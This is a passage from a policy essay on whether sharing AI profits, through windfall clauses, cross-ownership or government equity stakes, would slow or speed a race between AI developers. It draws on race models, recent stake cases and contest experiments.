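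Sharing with a rival is also more effective than sharing with a charity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose the winner gives a quarter of the prize to the loser, who values that money fully but values what the winner keeps at only half. By the same method as before, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.286 and the risk of disaster falls to 13.6 percent, almost the same result as giving half the prize to a well-liked cause. Each firm's expected payoff rises to 0.648, and neither firm has to care about a charity.

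Some developers already have a financial interest in a rival's success. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, Amazon's 14.6 percent of Anthropic was worth about $161 billion at the offer price when Anthropic listed its shares, and Google's 13.4 percent was worth about $147 billion. Both companies sell models that compete with Claude. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.6 percent by converting all its notes into shares, but it would first have to waive a limit on conversion.

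Microsoft's 27 percent of OpenAI was worth about $135 billion after the 2025 restructuring, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026). Microsoft also develops its own models and bought Anthropic shares at the listing. Amazon owns roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

The race model gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a stake. If Google's enmity towards Anthropic would otherwise be 0.5, owning 13.4 percent of Anthropic lowers it to 0.433. The follower's enmity limits the leader's safety, so the stake matters only when Anthropic is ahead and Google is deciding whether to overtake. In those races, the risk of disaster falls from 22.9 to about 20 percent. When Google is ahead, the risk doesn't change, because Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google.

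Amazon's position looks more like insurance against backing the wrong company. It gains if either Anthropic or OpenAI succeeds, but it doesn't decide how carefully either one tests its models, and its Anthropic shares carry no votes. OpenAI and Anthropic would have less fear of losing to each other if they owned shares in each other, but I know of no sign that they do.

These shareholders also profit from their rivals' growth in ways the models leave out. A company that rents out computing power earns more when its customers train larger models. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, Lichtenberg reports. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Google's investment of about $33 billion in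 Anthropic also helps pay for the race.

Larger stakes would hurt customers, because two developers that split their profits equally would have little reason to undercut each other's prices. Competition authorities would probably treat the arrangement much like a merger. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that American airline tickets were 3 to 7 percent more expensive because the same investors owned shares in competing airlines, although other economists dispute the finding.

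In its filing, Anthropic describes its cloud partners as investors, customers, distributors and competitors at once, and says the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to anticipate. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, has made a similar criticism. An agreement strong enough to calm the race would have to tie rivals together much more closely than the stakes that already worry her.

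## Checking whether the claim speeds the race up

In the race models, sharing the prize makes developers more careful only if the claim covers everyone in the race, the prize is mostly money, and the money is actually shared. A claim can fail any of these conditions, and it can also give its holder a reason to want the developer to go faster.

### Rivals outside the claim

If a claim slows one developer, the others gain. In Gan's model of the race, three laboratories each put half their computing power into research. If one cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, well under 1 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three cut back, the risk would fall to 6 percent. Gan's formulas also imply that the restrained laboratory's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent,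 so its owners would have little reason to keep going.

A share of profits would restrain a developer much less than that, but it could still shrink its lead, for instance because investors put in less money. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader that is 0.3 ahead when enmity is 0.5 has a safety level of 0.6. If a claim on the leader alone cuts its lead to 0.2, its safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 60 percent. The same claim on the follower alone would widen the lead to 0.4 and cut the chance of disaster to 20 percent. A voluntary claim is therefore riskiest when the most conscientious developer is also in the lead. Some of that danger is offset if the follower values the cause that receives the money, because it then minds losing less.

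Gan leaves out foreign rivals. An American fee on sales can reach a Chinese developer that sells in the United States, but not one that sells only in China. A Chinese company or government gains no new reason to accept second place if the windfall goes to American households, but gains at least a small one if it goes to the whole world.

If the US government took a stake in its developers, other governments might also do the same. A trade law blog post, *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), raises the question of whether the argument for public equity applies only to the US government. If every government owned part of its own developers, each would have a national champion to support.

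The best reply to the worry that a claim on profits speeds up the race is that a claim on all American developers doesn't change which of them is ahead. It takes away only part of their lead over foreign developers. This is reassuring while the lead is large, but as it shrinks, either foreign developers need to face a similar claim or the American rate needs to fall.

### Claims that start too late or too predictably

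OpenAI is currently racing at a loss, and the illustrative windfall clause of 2020 would not require it to pay anything for the decisions it makes during the race.

A claim on distant profits can still matter today, because investors who expected outsiders to take part of a windfall would pay less for shares now, and the developer would have less to spend. But under the 2020 brackets, the example company would give up only 4.7 percent of its profit in the windfall year. Even if investors had been certain of a windfall on that scale, Anthropic's $81 billion listing would have raised only about $4 billion less. A claim that starts late needs a high rate to have much effect on the early race.

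A claim with an announced start date may cause a rush. Norwegian oil companies hurried to submit plans before a generous tax rule expired, and developers would have the same reason to issue shares or finish training before a new claim took effect. A legislature can avoid the rush by applying the claim from the day it announces the proposal.

### Spending the profit first

Technology companies pay out little of what they earn. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, points out that Bernie Sanders's 5 percent dividend is about ten times the usual cash yield of their shares, and that money paid to investors can't be spent on frontier research. Cameron counts this against the plan, but for anyone who wants to slow the race, it is a reason to make developers pay out cash.

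A claim on profit speeds the race up if the company can reduce what it owes by buying more computing power. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much. If laboratories raise research from 50 to 95 percent of their computing power, they get through the dangerous period in 14.6 months instead of 18, and the risk rises from 75 to 81 percent. Nearly doubling research therefore saves less than a fifth of the time, so this kind of avoidance makes the race worse, but not drastically. A claim on revenue or shares avoids the problem. A limit on deductions for chips would too, although companies would then try to escape it by labeling ordinary research as safety work.

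Even good uses of the money can speed the race up a little. When safety research becomes 25 percent more productive in Gan's model, the laboratories respond to the extra safety by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent. The safety money is still well spent, since the risk falls to 66 percent, but it would have fallen to 63 percent at the old pace.

### Power and prestige

Tan assumes that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, would gain military and political dominance over the others. Sharing profits would not divide that dominance. If money makes up two fifths of the prize and the players split the money equally, the loser gets only a fifth of the whole prize. With this split and the numbers used earlier for Tan's model, a player would deploy its system once it was worth $333 billion, compared with $200 billion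 when nothing is shared.

Companies have similar motives on a smaller scale. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, and the company still competes at the frontier. They may compete because they think a careful developer should be in front, and taxing profits would do little to weaken that motive.

Laboratory experiments also suggest that people like winning for its own sake. In a 2010 experiment by the economist Roman Sheremeta, more than 40 percent of participants spent money trying to win a prize worth nothing. Sheremeta's 2013 review of 30 contest experiments found that participants typically spent 72 percent more than they would have if they cared only about the money.

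The usual answer to a race for power is an agreement that each side can verify. Tan expects checks on research to slow the race during development but to become unstable near the end, when one side might break away. To discourage that, Tan suggests a shared prize. Sharing the money could therefore support an agreement between states but could hardly replace one.

### When the holder wants the developer to win

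In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argue that a government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. They warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's shares, and that officials who buy software may favor companies the government partly owns. A president may also press a company to serve political goals and call it looking after the public's investment.

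None of this requires corruption. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) calls a government that is regulator, shareholder and policymaker at once "hardly a neutral referee" and warns that companies would learn to compete for its favour.

Their historical example is the car industry. After the bankruptcies of 2009, the Treasury controlled General Motors and owned part of Chrysler, and politicians lobbied both companies over dealership and factory closures. This is good evidence that public ownership attracts political pressure, but weaker evidence that a public owner is lenient about safety, since the pressure was mostly about jobs.

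Research on pollution comes closer to the question. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities under two American environmental laws. The government-owned ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. But governments ran these facilities themselves, which gave them more ways to resist a regulator than a fund with a minority stake would have.

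#### Buying insurance

Ethan Zuckerman writes in Prospect that developers offering shares may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* adds that companies with government shareholders might look to taxpayers for a bailout if the AI boom ended.

The insurance would be expensive. If a ban on OpenAI's best model would halve the company's value, giving away 5 percent would have to make such a ban about 10 percentage points less likely for the other owners to break even. That is a lot to expect from a minority shareholder that can change its mind, so goodwill may be a large part of the appeal. Consistent with this, two investors in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* saw the offer as a publicity stunt or a way to win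 favour.

#### How large the conflict is

The government already gains when AI companies do well, because the federal corporate tax takes 21 percent of their taxable profit, yet it still regulates them. A 5 percent stake looks minor next to that tax. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the government would lose about $426 million on that stake.

However, unlike a tax, a stake in one developer gives the government a reason to favour it. If a customer leaves OpenAI for an equally profitable competitor, the Treasury collects the same tax, but a government that owns shares only in OpenAI loses money. Equal stakes in all American developers would remove the favouritism among them, as Sam Altman's plan would if the others joined. The government would still have an interest in opposing a rule that slowed all of them. Under Sanders's bill, a 1 percent fall in AI companies' value would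 cost the fund $70 billion.

Favouring established companies might even slow the race. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The lack of competition that worries Huddleston and DeHaven would be bad for customers, and it would be safer only if the favoured companies were not also racing a foreign rival.

#### Keeping the fund apart from the regulators

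Supporters reply that a law can separate owning shares from regulating. Under Sanders's bill, the independent commission would hold the shares while other agencies went on regulating. Norway did something like this in 1972, when it gave oil policy to a ministry, technical oversight to a directorate and commercial operations to a state company.

The evidence suggests that whether separation works depends on the country. Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller compared ten oil-producing countries in 2011 and found that it had worked where institutions were capable and politics was competitive. The United States meets both conditions on paper, though President Trump's dismissal of commissioners from other independent agencies in 2025 makes the capability of its institutions less certain.

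Separating the offices also does not remove the recipients' interest in developers' profits. Households that receive a cheque can still ask Congress to protect it, and states that depended on tobacco payments helped cigarette makers avoid bankruptcy. Diversifying the holdings is a better remedy. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, reports that some of the largest public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic's listing. But a plan that owns thousands of companies has much less reason to protect one developer than a fund that holds only AI shares.

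### Four cases

Washington has recently regulated AI companies, negotiated for their shares and taken part of their suppliers' income, sometimes through the same officials.

In late June 2026 OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Six days later the *Financial Times* reported talks about giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval, and Lutnick was one of the officials with whom Altman had brought up the stake.

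Altman had the idea before the delay. He first pitched a government stake in early 2025, and *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) was already describing President Trump's plans for public equity on June 6. The delay may have made a friendly shareholder more attractive, but no deal followed, so the case can't show whether a stake would have led to a quicker release. Cameron cites a report that Altman had rejected the plan in private, and Trump said only "I might" when asked about it in October. The case does show how easily one official can end up handling both a company's gift and its permission to release.

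**The Fable order.** That same month the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its first on an AI model rather than hardware. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide for most of June and restored access on July 1. The government owned no Anthropic shares and was willing to seriously harm the company.

A 5 percent stake would probably not have stopped the order, since 5 percent of a month's sales was about $200 million at the time. But if the government had owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, the order would have removed OpenAI's chief competitor from the market. Anthropic's lawyers would have had an obvious argument that the order was meant to protect the government's investment, whatever the real reason.

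In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9 percent stake at $20.47 a share. The newsletter post *Wind of change* describes the stake as a passive holding that carried no board seats or voting rights and needed no new law. By early July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400 percent, making the stake worth more than $40 billion.

Axios notes that chip shares had risen broadly, so the gain does not show that officials favoured Intel. But the government now has a stake worth tens of billions of dollars in one chipmaker while it sets tariffs and export rules for that company's competitors. Giving up its votes does not remove this conflict, because a passive owner has the same financial interest as an active one and less power to ask for caution. Intel is one of many such holdings. By August 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington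 Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counted 30 announced government investments, worth $26.7 billion.

**The cut of chip sales to China.** Also in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling AI chips in China in exchange for export licences. Export controls exist to keep powerful chips from a rival, but the government collects this money only if it allows the sales. It would receive $1.5 billion on $10 billion of sales, and nothing if it refused the licences.

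Officials told Nvidia in July 2025 that it could resume selling its H20 chip to China, before the government claimed a share of the revenue, so the money did not cause that first decision. In December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China its much more capable H200, and that the government would take 25 percent. Supporters argue that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They may be right, but we would also expect a larger cut for a stronger chip if revenue had begun to influence the rule. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a claim that pays its holder more when a foreign competitor gets more computing power.

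### What experiments with contests have found

In a typical contest experiment, each participant receives some money and decides how much of it to spend on trying to win a prize. Economists call this spending "effort." In the simplest version, a lottery, a person who spends half of the total has a 50% chance of winning.

How a prize is shared matters a great deal in theory. Suppose four people who care only about money compete in a lottery for $100.

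| How the $100 is awarded | Spending per person | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| One winner takes it all | $18.75 | $75 |
| Divided in proportion to spending | $18.75 | $75 |
| Two prizes of $50, for different people | $14.58 | $58.33 |
| One prize of $50, with $50 going to outsiders | $9.38 | $37.50 |

Dividing a prize among competitors may therefore do little to slow them if they still have to compete for their shares. A fund that split a windfall among developers by market share would resemble the second row. The shares that slow the race in Tan's model are different because the loser receives them whatever it does.

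Experiments only partly agree with the theory. *Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests* describes a comparison of four designs in which one large prize drew the most effort, and two equal prizes drew less than two unequal ones. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, also found the highest effort when the best performer took everything. In an earlier version with the same title, Sheremeta, Masters and Cason (2012) reported that people spent more in lotteries than when they divided the prize in proportion, although theory predicts equal spending.

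Shupp, Sheremeta and colleagues (2013) found the opposite in *Resource allocation contests*. They compared three contests that should also have produced equal spending, and the single prize drew less spending than either proportional sharing or several prizes. When people can choose whether to enter, proportional prizes attract more contestants and raise total achievement, because weaker competitors no longer give up in advance. In AI, a shared prize might keep a trailing laboratory in a race it would otherwise leave.

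Theory offers some reasons for the disagreement. Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, show that more unequal prizes can raise or lower effort, depending on how likely the contestants are to be strong or weak. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) finds that when people feel losses more keenly than gains, a manager who wants the most effort and knows little about how burdensome that effort is should pay everyone the same except the person in last place, who gets less. An agreement that shared a windfall with every developer except the one in last place could encourage effort in the same way.

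#### A race with safe and unsafe choices

The experiment closest to an AI race is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). The analysis covered 338 online participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. But a winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The risk was proportionally lower for a winner who had done so only some of the time.

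Their main prediction failed, because players in the 60 and 90 percent groups were about equally likely to choose the unsafe option. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, a player who was level and had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe if the rival had just played unsafe. When both had just played safe, each step ahead cut the odds by about a quarter. That second result only just reached statistical significance and disappeared when they excluded the players' first choices, so the title overstates the evidence.

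Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary how the prize was shared, but the payoffs of their game can be used to predict the effect of sharing it. The table shows what a player can expect to earn by always making the same choice in a race of average length (nine rounds), first under the game's actual rules and then if the two players split the 100-unit prize regardless of who won.

| Greatest risk and rival's choice | Unsafe, winner takes all | Safe, winner takes all | Unsafe, prize split | Safe, prize split |
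|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, safe rival | 109 | 59 | 64 | 59 |
| 10%, unsafe rival | 61 | 5 | 61 | 55 |
| 60%, safe rival | 49 | 59 | 29 | 59 |
| 60%, unsafe rival | 27 | 5 | 27 | 55 |

At a risk of 60 percent, a player facing an unsafe rival does better by being unsafe too. If the players split the prize, each does better by being safe whatever the other does. At a risk of 10 percent, splitting the prize removes most, but not all, of the reward for being unsafe. If the risk were 60 percent and half the prize went to the public while the winner kept the rest, a player facing an unsafe rival would still do better by being unsafe, getting 17 units instead of 5.

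Real players might respond less than this. Many chose unsafe development even at a risk of 90 percent, when it was rarely worthwhile. None of these experiments tested AI development. Participants spent small sums or chose between two buttons, and the harm from an unsafe choice fell only on the player who made it, not on the rival or the public. Repeating this game with a split prize would be inexpensive, and a designer would learn more from it than from another contest over tokens.

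### Signs that a claim is pushing the wrong way

Someone monitoring a claim could look for these:

- The claim binds the leading developer but not its closest rival.
- The government owns shares in some domestic developers and not in others.
- The officials who negotiate the stake also decide when a model can be released.
- The holder earns more when it permits something it is supposed to restrict.
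- A developer's spending on computing power rises as its payments to the holder fall.
- Developers hurry to train models or issue shares before the claim takes effect.
- Recipients, or politicians on their behalf, oppose a safety delay because of what it would cost them.
- Developers readily give up money but resist any limit on what they can build.
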